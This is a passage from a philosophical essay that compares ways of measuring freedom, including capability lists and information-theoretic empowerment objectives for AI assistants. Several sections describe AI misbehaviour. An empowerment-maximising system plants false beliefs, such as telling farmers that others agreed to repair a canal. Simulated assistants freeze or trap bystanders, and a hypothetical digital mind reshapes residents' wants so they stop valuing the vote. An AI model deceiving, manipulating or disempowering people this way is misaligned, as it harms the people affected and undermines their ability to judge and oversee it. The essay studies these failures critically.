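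Jones and Sugden found that these principles conflict with indifference whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another, as they presumably prefer walking home to hopping:

- {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant;
- {hop} ∼ {walk}, by indifference;
- {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}, because hopping is not significant.

Together, these imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* derives a similar contradiction from five conditions that all seem plausible if freedom of choice is valuable in itself. The obvious solution is to drop indifference, as Sen would, but then one set can offer more freedom than another simply because its only option is better.

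Pattanaik and Xu considered reasonable preferences in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). One of their rules counts only the options in a set that some reasonable person would rank best. This does not yet answer Sen, since each of three terrible options may be somebody's favourite among the three. Puppe and Xu describe another of these rules in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. It also excludes any option that every reasonable person would reject for something in the other set, so three terrible options count as zero against three good ones.

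The value judgement lies in deciding which preferences are reasonable. In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), Foster compares two sets of options by asking whether, for every preference in a chosen collection, the first set contains an option at least as good as everything in the second. He shows that, depending on the collection, this method can reproduce plain counting or a ranking by one person's favourite option. If we treat a passion for paintwork as reasonable, the red and blue cars count as two options again. If we decide that no reasonable person would want to vote on local rules, the town's residents lose nothing by not having the vote.

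Puppe and Xu mention several possible collections, including a person's own points of view, the preferences of everyone in her society, and all the preferences a reasonable person could conceivably have. The choice matters a great deal when something can shape what people want. If we use the preferences of everyone in society, a system that persuaded the whole society to stop wanting the vote could abolish it without reducing anyone's measured freedom. To avoid this, the collection has to stay fixed when people's wants change. But then someone must decide which wants to include, which is much like deciding which options matter.

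Counting only essential options can also produce a circular ranking. Puppe and Xu call an option essential in a set if removing it would reduce freedom. They study a rule that combines two sets and counts how many of the combined set's essential options come from each. Suppose nobody would bother with three old bicycles if they could have a car, but every option is otherwise essential. The three bicycles then beat a plane ticket and a boat ticket by 3 to 2, the two tickets beat the car by 2 to 1, and the car beats the three bicycles by 1 to 0. A government could not use such a ranking to decide which set to provide.

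### Counting how different the options are

Another repair is to try to measure the differences between options directly, without using preferences. Klemisch-Ahlert places options on scales such as speed and cost, and counts a new one as adding freedom only if it lies outside the range the existing ones span (their convex hull). If a commuter can choose between a 10-minute and a 60-minute journey at the same price, a 30-minute journey at that price adds nothing. Cars that differ only in colour count as one option unless colour is one of the scales, so someone has to choose the scales. Her method also leaves Sen's objection unanswered. It measures only the spread of the options, so three terrible options count as offering as much freedom as three good ones with the same spread.

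The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a more flexible method in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They list the attributes that options can have, give each attribute a weight, and add up the weights of all the attributes that at least one option in the set has. An attribute that several options share counts once. Suppose that being a car has weight 5, offering travel without driving has weight 5, and being red and being blue have weight 1 each:

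- red car and blue car: 5 + 1 + 1 = 7;
- red car and train: 5 + 1 + 5 = 11.

This gives the answer most of us expected, but only because travel has more weight than colour, and the arithmetic does not require that. If each colour had weight 10, the two cars would score 25, and the red car and the train only 20.

Klemisch-Ahlert reaches a similar result by giving weights to the options themselves. She thinks an option that combines good nutrition with basic liberties should not count the same as one that combines starvation with severe restrictions. If we drop indifference and rank sets by the sum of their options' positive weights, the ranking still satisfies strict monotonicity and independence. But she proves that all such rankings agree on two sets only when one contains the other. For any other pair, either set can rank higher, depending on the weights.

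### Carter on freedom apart from its options

Under all these repairs, freedom is more valuable when the options are better or more varied. Some philosophers think freedom also has a value of its own. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) distinguished freedom's intrinsic value from its role as a means to other things. Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) went further, arguing that freedom has "non-specific" value, which we cannot fully explain by the value of the particular things a person is free to do. Similarly, we can be glad of an extra thousand dollars without having anything in mind to buy.

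One of Carter's reasons is that we don't know which options will turn out to matter. A government in 1900 that protected only options of known value would have had little reason to protect the Wright brothers' attempts to fly. Another reason is that having a range of options, whatever they are, is part of being an agent who directs her own life.

If Carter is right, every list leaves something out, because nobody can list options whose value is still undiscovered. This is a good reason to protect a wide range of options as well as the items on a list, but it doesn't justify protecting only the total. Carter accepts that particular freedoms also have value of their own. He also uses the idea of undiscovered value to explain part of what is wrong with paternalism.

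Carter also needs a way of counting options that does not depend on how we describe them, so he measures the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions a person can perform. By this measure a new colour of car adds almost nothing and a railway adds a lot. But a vote also adds almost nothing, because it is a pencil mark that takes a few seconds to make. Its importance would have to come from its specific value, which Carter deliberately leaves out of his measure of total freedom.

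### Empowerment, measured in bits

AI researchers have a similar measure, which they call empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and later states of the world. The term comes from the theory of communication, where it means the most information a channel can carry. Here the person's actions are the signal sent, and what happens afterwards is the signal received. If A is the action and S′ the later state, then

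empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where I(A; S′) is the mutual information, meaning how many bits we learn about the state from knowing the action, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions.

When the result of every action is certain, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable courses of events, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person who can bring about any of 8 distinct outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, a person with 2 has 1 bit, and a person with 1 has none. More outcomes always mean more bits, so in such cases empowerment ranks option sets exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does, and all the objections to that rule apply.

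Empowerment improves on a simple count when results are uncertain. Suppose a person has two buttons for two doors, but each button opens the wrong door 10% of the time. Her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, instead of the 1 bit she would have if the buttons always worked. If the doors open at random whatever she presses, her empowerment is 0 bits, even though she still has two buttons.

Empowerment does not depend on what the person wants or does, because of the maximum in its formula. But many recent studies use "effective empowerment", which is easier to estimate. It drops the maximum and measures the mutual information for the way the person behaves. Someone who can reach 8 outcomes but always picks the same one has 3 bits of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment. If an AI system talked her into choosing at random, her effective empowerment would rise to 3 bits although her options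 had not changed. Effective empowerment therefore fails the test in the previous section as a standard for protecting people.

### Training assistants to empower their users

Researchers have also tried training a coding assistant to empower the programmer it works with. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop coding assistants from writing long blocks of code based on wrong guesses about what the programmer intends. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of a human-written program is. The researchers then train the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and to stop there. The assistant thus writes the routine parts and leaves the next part, where there is a real choice to make, to the programmer.

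When another AI model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the new assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the comparison assistant, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

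The gain in solved problems is the better evidence that the assistant made people able to do more. A user who prefers an assistant or accepts its suggestions is expressing a preference, and expressed preferences can mislead, as the user ratings in *Who's in Charge?* showed.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that maximising empowerment can also go wrong in principle, because the measure does not refer to anyone's goals. Suppose an assistant can give a bedridden woman one of two control panels. One has 8 switches for 8 coloured lamps, which can make 256 patterns, or 8 bits. The other has 4 buttons, which bring food, water, a doctor or a taxi, so it gives her only 2 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will give her the lamp panel.

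Now suppose someone has rewired her 4 buttons so that each brings the wrong thing. If she keeps pressing the button labelled with what she wants, she never gets it. But what arrives still depends on what she presses, so the panel still gives her 2 bits. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and the ability to attain goals were correlated, but their measures agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

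Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore start from goals, drawing on Sen. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate the probability C(g) that she would attain it if she tried, reduced somewhat for delay. Her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, 8 goals that she could attain for certain give her 3 bits, as before. But 8 goals with a 50% chance each give her log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit, the same as 2 certain ones.

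The measure also accounts for human mistakes, which become more common when people have too many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options in a simple menu is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably people choose, as in the preference model above. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, an assistant would offer about 6 options. They also predict that the assistant would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. These predictions come from small theoretical models. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a simple simulated world and called for tests with real people.

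Changing what a person wants would not raise her power by this measure, because it covers goals she might have as well as those she has, but changing her beliefs could. Heitzig and Potham warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make their goals harder to attain. For example, it could falsely tell each farmer in a valley that all the others have agreed to repair a canal, so that they all turn up and repair it. Nussbaum's list would give people grounds to object, since it includes the ability to reflect critically on one's plans as a separate item.

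Heitzig and Potham also require that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. If the set of possible goals includes a separate goal for each colour of car, as in the example of the red and blue cars, each counts as much as being able to see a doctor. Heitzig and Potham rejected using a list of fundamental capabilities because such a list is difficult to compile and an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. They still have to choose the set of possible goals, and they acknowledge that a convenient but inaccurate choice could mislead the system.

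### When helping one person disempowers another

So far the assistant has had only one person to consider, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They simulated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes, in which a user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. They trained assistants to help only the user, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts, out of 100 for each type of assistant, in which the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant.

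| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any aim concerning the bystander. Some that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest this was probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the assistants' predictions. The bystanders were simple programs that did not adapt, so the percentages do not apply to offices or homes. But an assistant that books all the best meeting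 rooms for one manager would harm that manager's colleagues in much the same way.

Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They gave both people equal weight and noted that there is no obviously correct way to set the weights.

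Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that protects people with little power. If person h has I(h) bits of power, they measure the power of the whole group as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(h)),

where a larger ξ means more aversion to inequality. Let ξ be 1, and suppose two people have 1 bit each. The group's power is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits while the other rises to x bits, it becomes −log₂(1 + 2^(−x)), which is below 0 however large x is. No gain to the other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice. With ξ = 1, large enough gains to two other people still could, but with ξ = 2 it would take gains to at least four.

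This resembles Nussbaum's refusal to let a high average excuse leaving some people below the threshold. But it protects only the number of choices, so a person's last bit could be a choice between two brands of washing powder.

### Nussbaum against freedom as a general goal

Nussbaum thinks that no society should make freedom in general its goal, and she criticises Sen for writing as if a society could. She doubts the goal is even coherent, because some freedoms limit others. If rich people are free to make large donations to political campaigns, other people's votes are worth less. If businesses are free to pollute, citizens are not free to enjoy a clean environment. If landowners are free to keep all their land, a government cannot redistribute any to the poor. She adds that a person is free to do something only if other people are constrained from interfering.

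The charge of incoherence is too strong. Yang and colleagues added up the empowerment of two people who were in each other's way, and a government could in principle try to maximise such a total. But it would first have to choose weights, and Nussbaum's examples show why that choice matters. A count that weighted all freedoms equally would give no reason to favour a family's freedom to breathe clean air over a company's freedom to pollute.

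Nussbaum also argues that freedoms differ in kind. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and a society can restrict it without injustice, whereas justice requires the right to vote. The amounts people would pay for these freedoms do not reflect this difference. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would vote only if someone paid them. Other freedoms are bad. Laws against marital rape and sexual harassment take away freedoms that men have had and often defended in the name of liberty, and she argues that women cannot have equality unless men lose them.

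Nussbaum reports that Sen replied to these points in a public discussion in Bielefeld in July 2001. He said freedom is always good in itself even though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good even though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied. A strong man can use his strength to carry a child out of a fire, but some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty or an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. There is no good way to use them, and she thinks it absurd to call them good in themselves.

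## Choosing the items by philosophical argument

A list of particular capabilities avoids the problems of counting options, but someone has to choose what goes on it. Nussbaum relies mainly on philosophical argument. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and proposes what such a life requires. She tests these items against firm moral judgements and rival theories, then compares the result with what people want under fair conditions. Only this last step depends on people's wants, so a digital mind that reshapes wants could do the most obvious damage there.

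### From dignity to a list

In 2003, Nussbaum described a life with dignity as one in which "truly human functioning" is available, an idea she takes from Karl Marx's manuscripts of 1844. Such a life requires more than survival. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains that, on this view, someone who cannot use powers such as creative self-expression is living more like an animal than a human being. This would be true of a labourer whose employer feeds and houses him but whose work leaves him no time to think, talk or play.

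The idea of dignity doesn't produce ten items by itself. *The Foundations of Capability Theory* (Claassen and Düwell, 2012) describes how Nussbaum reached them in her early essays, by asking which features make us recognise a creature as human. She took this method from Greek myths, which place human beings between the beasts and the gods. Creatures that looked like us but lived forever, or that wanted to die as soon as possible, would seem too different from us to be human, so she includes life. A creature that treated animals exactly like stones would not seem human either, so she includes relations with other species. She includes play because a society that could not laugh would seem strange and frightening.

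Claassen and Düwell reply with a character called the Humorless Warrior, who never jokes, rarely laughs and prefers to settle conflicts by fighting. His traits are recognisably human, and aggression is at least as common as a sense of humour, yet Nussbaum's list protects laughing and not fighting. Nussbaum answers that an ability has a moral claim only if it passes an ethical evaluation, and she gives cruelty as an example of one that fails. Claassen and Düwell find this puzzling, because asking what is human was supposed to be the ethical evaluation. If Nussbaum needs a further judgement to keep cruelty off the list, then she has not chosen the items by asking what is human.

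They are right about the word, but the objection weakens Nussbaum's case only a little, since she never claimed to derive the list from biology. It does mean that the list's justification depends almost entirely on the moral judgements she uses to test the items.

### Testing the items against firm judgements

Nussbaum tests her theory using reflective equilibrium, a method she takes from Rawls. We set out a theory and compare it with "fixed points", the moral judgements we are surest of. Where they conflict, we change whichever we have less reason to keep, and we continue until the two fit together. Her example of a fixed point, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that rape damages human dignity.

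Rival theories go through the same test. If society should simply add up existing preferences, then Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay for heavier work is a reason to leave her pay as it is. Most people who hear her story will be more confident that this conclusion is wrong than that the theory is right. Nussbaum calls her argument only a first step, because a full defence would compare the list in detail with every serious competitor, which she doubts anyone will ever finish doing.

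Some critics think this method has the same weakness as the method it replaces. Claassen and Düwell cite the philosopher L. W. Sumner and the political theorist Keith Dowding, who ask why people's judgements about capabilities should be more reliable than their preferences, when deprivation can distort both. A woman whose family taught her that politics is for men may say both that she doesn't want to vote and that women shouldn't vote.

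A judgement, unlike a preference, has to fit with a person's other beliefs. If a woman says that women ought not to vote, we can ask how that fits with her belief that she knows more than her husband about the village well. Nussbaum also wants to replace untested judgements with those of people who have wide experience and have tested their views against competing ones. This helps as long as the upbringing that distorted some of a person's beliefs did not distort them all.

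### Between counting every preference and ignoring them all

Nussbaum thinks that wants adapt to injustice, but she still consults them. She places her view between two extremes. One is subjective welfarism, which counts all existing preferences equally. She calls the other platonism, though she is not sure that Plato held it. A platonist thinks that whether people want something is irrelevant to whether it is good, and would override their wants whenever an independent argument showed those wants to be mistaken.

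She respects the motive behind each extreme. Welfarists don't want to impose anything alien on people, and platonists have noticed how often power and greed get in the way of justice. But a welfarist would have left the women of Andhra Pradesh without clean water because they were not asking for it. A platonist would think it unimportant that the women were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back.

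In Nussbaum's own view, desire has two roles, one of which is to help find items for the list. When people from many cultures meet without intimidation or hierarchy, they may point out something the philosopher has neglected, and their agreement suggests the list could become the basis of a political consensus.

The other role of informed desire is to give the items limited support. A political conception has to be stable, and like Rawls she wants it to be stable because people endorse it, not just because they accept it as a truce between groups that would each prefer something else. Showing that people would endorse it requires referring to their informed desires. She also holds that desires deserve some respect in themselves, because people are "active and striving beings". If the vast majority had never wanted these capabilities, she writes, there might still be arguments that they were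 good for people, but one very important political reason for securing them would be gone.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon accepts that desire can help identify items for the list but doubts that it can justify including them. He thinks satisfying a desire matters if it brings pleasure, and that otherwise a desire only points towards things whose value we must establish in another way. If we should attend to people's desires out of respect for those people, he thinks the value lies in the respect, not the desire. Nussbaum finds most of this convincing and describes their remaining disagreement, over what a desire is, as narrow. Following Aristotle, she understands desire as reaching out for what seems good, so it already contains an evaluation. If she is right, ignoring what people want means ignoring part of their intelligence.

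The comparison with informed desire is not fully independent of the list. As Nussbaum acknowledges, the conditions for informed desire, to which she adds security against desperate want, closely resemble several items on the list. People who meet under a rule of equal respect are unlikely to conclude that equal respect is unimportant, so their agreement is weak evidence for that item. Their views are more informative about items that the conditions leave out, such as property and relations with other species, the two items Nussbaum uses to illustrate her method.

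### Property and other species

Early versions of the list included little about property, which Nussbaum regarded as merely a means to other things. She had also come to associate property rights with indifference to the poor, because people at the American law school where she taught constantly invoked these rights to attack the redistribution of wealth.

Women in India changed her mind. They demanded the same inheritance and property rights as men, and they cared deeply about being able to acquire land in their own names. She concluded that her thinking had been "muddled". She now believed that property helps people define themselves and strengthens their bargaining position. The revised item does not commit her to the views she had disliked. If property matters for everyone's capabilities, that can be a reason to take some from the rich, and she supports the land reform in West Bengal,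 which took second homes from wealthy citizens.

Her first draft did not include relations with other species. Scandinavian participants in the project insisted on adding them, saying that for them no life without such relations could be truly human, and many others agreed on reflection. Some participants from South Asia disagreed. They disliked animals and thought it a romantic "Green Party flourish" to add this item when people were suffering. Other critics complained that the whole list was too centred on human beings, and that animals should not appear only because of their relationship to people.

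Nussbaum says the question is unresolved and that the disagreement should lower our confidence in the item. She has kept it on her list, partly because she still believes in it and partly because including it does not oblige anyone to keep a dog or walk in a wood.

She listened in both cases, but she gave property a prominent place because of strong desire for it and kept nature on the list despite strong indifference to it. This asymmetry is consistent with her method, which gives more weight to a desire for something good than to the lack of one. It also makes adding items to the list easier than removing them.

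### Why people do not want to go back

Nussbaum's main evidence that people's desires support the list is that those who gain these capabilities do not want to lose them. Elster had distinguished wants that come from learning, which change in one direction, from wants that come from habit, which can change back. Nussbaum reports that women who learn to read find it valuable and even delightful, and do not wish to undo the change. She says the same of women who gain better health and sanitation, political liberties or the ability to stand up to domestic violence. By contrast, people who get used to living close to nature can also get used to living without it, which adds to her doubts about that item.

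Nussbaum argues that women who return from paid work to the home, or go back to wearing the veil, have changed how they live without giving up the opportunity to live otherwise. Her example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted having given up the veil but vehemently opposed making it compulsory when a political lobby asked for her help. Khala thought the problem was men's conduct, and that men should restrain themselves instead of taking the choice away from other women. To refute Nussbaum's argument, critics would need to find women who had all the central capabilities, were fully informed and unafraid, and then campaigned to deny those capabilities to every woman.

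Iran seems to offer such a case, since women there apparently campaigned for general restrictions. Nussbaum thinks it extremely unlikely that they foresaw and wanted such a repressive regime, and adds that it has not been stable. This is the least convincing part of her argument. The Islamic Republic had already lasted 21 years when her book was published. If we also assume that any woman who would give up these capabilities must be misinformed or afraid, no evidence could count against the claim.

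People's reluctance to go back may have other causes too. In the endowment effect, described earlier, people value a thing more once they have it, whether or not they are owed it. Nussbaum herself remarks that privileged people get used to pampering and become unusually discontented when it stops. A husband whose wife waits on him may be as unwilling to go back to cooking for himself as she is to go back to being illiterate. We need the independent argument for the list to show that her literacy is an entitlement and his being waited on is only a comfort.

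Nussbaum also admits that her account is incomplete, because it covers what women come to want for themselves but not what men are willing to grant them. She ends her discussion with Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti" (1913). The narrator loves his educated young wife and sees that his family's cruelty is making her ill. A doctor warns that she must get away from them. He could leave with her, but his father shouts at him and he does nothing. She soon dies. He had the facts and knew what was right, but he still acted out of habit. A consensus on the list may therefore be hard to reach even where informed desire favours it.

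### What survives when wants can be reshaped

If desires are so malleable, Nussbaum asks, couldn't any political scheme justify itself by pointing to desires that it has formed? She concedes that this would be a powerful objection if desires were adaptive through and through. Her answer is that the human personality has a structure partly independent of culture. The ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus observed that no argument can convince a hungry and thirsty person that he is neither. Nussbaum thinks that desires for food, mobility, security, health and the use of reason are similarly lasting, and that culture "can blunt, but cannot altogether remove" them. (She does not infer that whatever is lasting is good, since aggression may be lasting too.)

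Suppose a digital mind runs the services of the town described earlier and can reshape the residents' wants as thoroughly as it likes. No current system is known to have that power. The flattering chatbots in the experiments described above made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel, which is a much smaller change than removing a basic desire.

Nussbaum's answer protects bodily needs best against such a mind. But Sextus was describing a limit on argument, and drugs can already suppress appetite where argument cannot. Her answer protects voting, property and play less well, since they are not among the lasting desires she names. Even the lasting desires may be too weak to serve as evidence, as the malnourished but uncomplaining women of Andhra Pradesh show. A system can make people's answers misleading just by weakening a desire, without removing it.

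The independent argument for the items moves from dignity, through firm moral judgements, to what a person must be able to do and be. It does not depend on the residents wanting these things, so if it was sound before the system reshaped their wants, it is still sound afterwards. Nussbaum's rule for adaptive preferences also still applies. Under that rule, a habitual preference for going without an item on the list does not count when society chooses its basic principles, but an equally habitual preference for having it does.

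People still have to assess the argument, though, and a system that could change their wants this thoroughly could probably change their moral judgements too. If it convinced the residents that some people are born to obey, they could reason carefully from that judgement and reach an equilibrium in which political participation had no place. Nobody in the town would then be able to recognise the case for the vote, even though it would be as good as before.

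Desire loses most of its force as support when a system can shape what residents want. Their later approval no longer shows that an arrangement is good, because the system could have produced approval of almost any arrangement. Stability no longer shows it either. Nussbaum expects regimes that thwart central capabilities to be unstable because people go on wanting what they lack, but the system can stop them wanting it. Her appeal to respect is also weaker, because while we have reason to respect a desire as a person's own reaching out for what seems good, we have much less reason to defer to one that a system installed for its own convenience.

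Some invented numbers show how much evidence disappears. Suppose the system has taken away the vote, and we ask one resident whether she wants it back. Before asking, we think voting is as likely to belong on the list as not. The table gives the probability that she says yes in each case, and the probability we should then assign to voting belonging on the list.

| | Says yes if voting belongs on the list | Says yes if it does not | Our estimate after a yes | Our estimate after a no |
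|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reshaping | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Heavy reshaping | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

If a system has not reshaped residents' preferences, a resident who says no when asked whether they want an item, such as the vote, gives strong evidence against it. Heavy reshaping makes a no nearly useless as evidence, because almost everyone says no whether or not the item belongs on the list. Asking more residents would help little, because the same system shaped them all. But a yes becomes even stronger evidence for the item, because it comes from someone who still wants the vote after heavy pressure not to. Anyone checking a list in these conditions should therefore give more weight to the few who object than to the many who are content.

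Judgements that people recorded before the shaping began could replace some of the lost evidence. If, while they still had the vote, the residents had written down what it was for and what would count as a good reason to give it up, investigators could later compare those views with the residents' new ones. Investigators could also ask people in other towns whom the system had never influenced.

Earlier judgements can also be wrong. The widows near Calcutta in 1944 had adapted long before any computer could have influenced them, and keeping to an early version of Nussbaum's list would have preserved her mistake about property. So an old record should be used to detect changes that need explaining, not to veto them. When Nussbaum changed her mind about property, she could say what she had heard and why it mattered, and others could check her reasons. If the residents have stopped valuing the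 vote and nobody can point to a fact or experience that justifies the change, we should suspect that the system caused it.

### Agency as a rival foundation

Claassen and Düwell want a foundation that leaves less to judgement. Nussbaum argued in her early essays that anyone who rejects an item must give up a great deal. For example, someone who argues with others that a solitary life is best is already relying on their company. Claassen and Düwell reply that some people will accept that loss. The Humorless Warrior can deny that laughter matters and still lead a recognisably human life. They prefer the approach of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried in *Reason and Morality* (1978) to show that nobody who acts at all can consistently deny certain rights.

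Gewirth starts from agency, meaning the ability to act voluntarily for a purpose. In outline, his argument goes as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I must regard that purpose as good enough to pursue.
2. I cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and some well-being, so I must regard these as goods I need.
3. I must therefore claim a right that others not deprive me of them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other such agent.

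Critics have often attacked the third step. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something in order to act does not give a person a right to it. Claassen and Düwell do not try to settle that dispute, but they see no reason in principle why the same form of argument could not support a list of capabilities.

Agency also provides a way to rank the items, which Nussbaum refuses to do. Gewirth distinguishes three kinds of goods. Basic goods, such as life and health, are those a person needs in order to act at all. "Nonsubtractive" goods preserve her existing ability to achieve her purposes, and "additive" goods increase that ability. When rights conflict, the good that is more necessary for action generally takes priority, so protecting someone's life comes before giving someone else a playground.

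Claassen and Düwell suggest taking practical reason off Nussbaum's list and using it to select everything else. A capability would then belong only if practical reason required it. Humour, sex and relations with other species would probably go, along with any claim to protect the Warrior's fighting. Affiliation would lose the special place Nussbaum gives it. Claassen later developed his own agency-based theory in *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018). The theory centres on people's ability to choose among their society's practices and move between them.

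Gewirth's argument still applies when someone reshapes people's wants, because it assumes only that people have purposes, not any particular ones. The town's residents would still need freedom and well-being after the system had replaced all their aims, and they would have the same rights as before.

The drawback is that the list may be very short. Residents without a vote can still act voluntarily for purposes, including ones a machine has given them, so it is not obvious that what happened to them is wrong under Gewirth's thin notion of agency. But his idea of freedom includes long-term control over one's own behaviour by unforced choice, and an installed purpose might violate that. Claassen's richer notion handles this case better but is easier to dispute, because a critic can act and, without contradiction, deny that moving between practices matters.

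There is also a question of whether agency gives the right reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas justified women's rights against various abuses as preconditions for taking part in politics, and Nussbaum objected that this was too indirect and put things in the wrong order. A similar complaint applies here. Rape does damage a woman's ability to act, but that seems an incomplete account of why it is wrong. Agency gives a firmer argument for fewer items, while Nussbaum's appeal to dignity covers more of what people care about and depends more heavily on judgement. (Whether either would hold for beings very unlike us is a matter for a later section.)

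### Jaggar on who is in charge

Alison Jaggar (2006) objects in *Reasoning about well-being* that Nussbaum's method lets philosophers decide which desires are informed and which are corrupt or mistaken. They consult other people mainly for ideas, and nothing obliges them to question their own convictions in the same way. Since many of the people whose desires they discount live in poor countries with a history of colonial rule, Jaggar considers the method illiberal and, when Western philosophers use it, likely to be neocolonial.

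Jaggar adds that reflective equilibrium shows only that a set of judgements is coherent. Other people, she argues, might reach a different but equally coherent set. She also finds Nussbaum's evidence of agreement thin, because it includes very few long conversations with non-Western women outside universities and aid organisations. She does not reject capabilities but wants inclusive discussion to be their main justification. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* takes up her criticism and proposes discourse ethics, in which norms get their authority from free discussion among those they affect.

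The two revisions give each side some support. Indian women persuaded Nussbaum that she was wrong about property, so someone using the method can learn that she is wrong. But Nussbaum herself decided that she had been wrong, and she kept an item on other species even though some South Asian participants saw no need for it.

Nussbaum responds to the charge of colonialism by quoting Jawaharlal Nehru, who led India's independence movement and became its first prime minister. Writing in a British prison, he said that most Indians had come to think like the servants in an English country house, whose highest ambition was to be promoted upstairs. For him, recognising an adaptive preference was a step towards independence, which shows that the idea is not colonial in itself. But this does not fully answer Jaggar, who was worried about outsiders, because Nehru was describing his own people and included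 himself.

A better reply is that every procedure depends on somebody's values. If all desires count equally, so does a man's desire for an obedient wife. If the discussion must be free of intimidation and give everyone an equal voice, its organisers have already relied on part of Nussbaum's list. Jaggar's alternative therefore needs some judgements that the discussion did not produce. Her criticism is still a good reason to consult more people and to let them remove items as well as add them.

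A philosopher who publishes a list cannot impose it, and citizens can read Nussbaum's arguments and reject them. A digital mind that ran a town's services, however, could decide that the people who objected to its list were misinformed and act on that decision without persuading anyone. Jaggar's remedy of hearing everybody would then be more necessary, but it would work only if the system had not already shaped what people had to say.

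## Choosing the items by public reasoning

Jaggar wanted inclusive discussion to be the main justification for a list, and Sen has long held a similar view. He thinks the people who will live with a list should choose its items by arguing about them in public, and should be free to change their minds. This gives citizens more control than Nussbaum's method does, but it makes the list depend on the quality of their discussion. A digital mind that influenced the discussion could influence what the list protects.

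### Sen's case against a final list

Sen often lists capabilities himself and does not mind when others do. He objects to a list that theorists draw up without public discussion and then treat as complete for every society and every purpose. Sen (2004) compared such a list to a mausoleum in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*.

Different purposes require different lists of capabilities. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen to help design an index for comparing countries, which became the Human Development Index. They had to calculate it from available statistics, so they used a very short list. A court deciding what rights people have would need a much longer one.

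Priorities among capabilities also depend on circumstances. Nourishment deserves priority where people are dying of hunger, but shelter may deserve more where people are well fed but homeless. Sen rejects any fixed order in which the smallest gain in one would always outweigh the largest gain in the other. New technology can also make a capability more important. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. By 2005, Sen thought that access to the internet mattered to all Indians.

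Even when circumstances stay the same, discussion can show people that something matters. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which few people had clearly recognised before. If theorists leave such a freedom off a final list, it will have no weight in later decisions.

Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, adds a reason he thinks Sen should have given: people who receive even an excellent list from someone else are not running their own lives, as they would be if they chose the list themselves. His example is the Huaorani, a small Indigenous people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, whose region was changing because of oil drilling and new settlers. One village combined its traditional way of living with literacy and other modern tools. On Crocker's reading of Sen, what matters is that the villagers decided together what to keep and give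 up.

Most of Sen's objections do not apply to Nussbaum's list, which she words generally and has already revised. Sen calls it extremely useful for specifying minimal rights against deprivation. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about what follows when a society discusses an item and rejects it.

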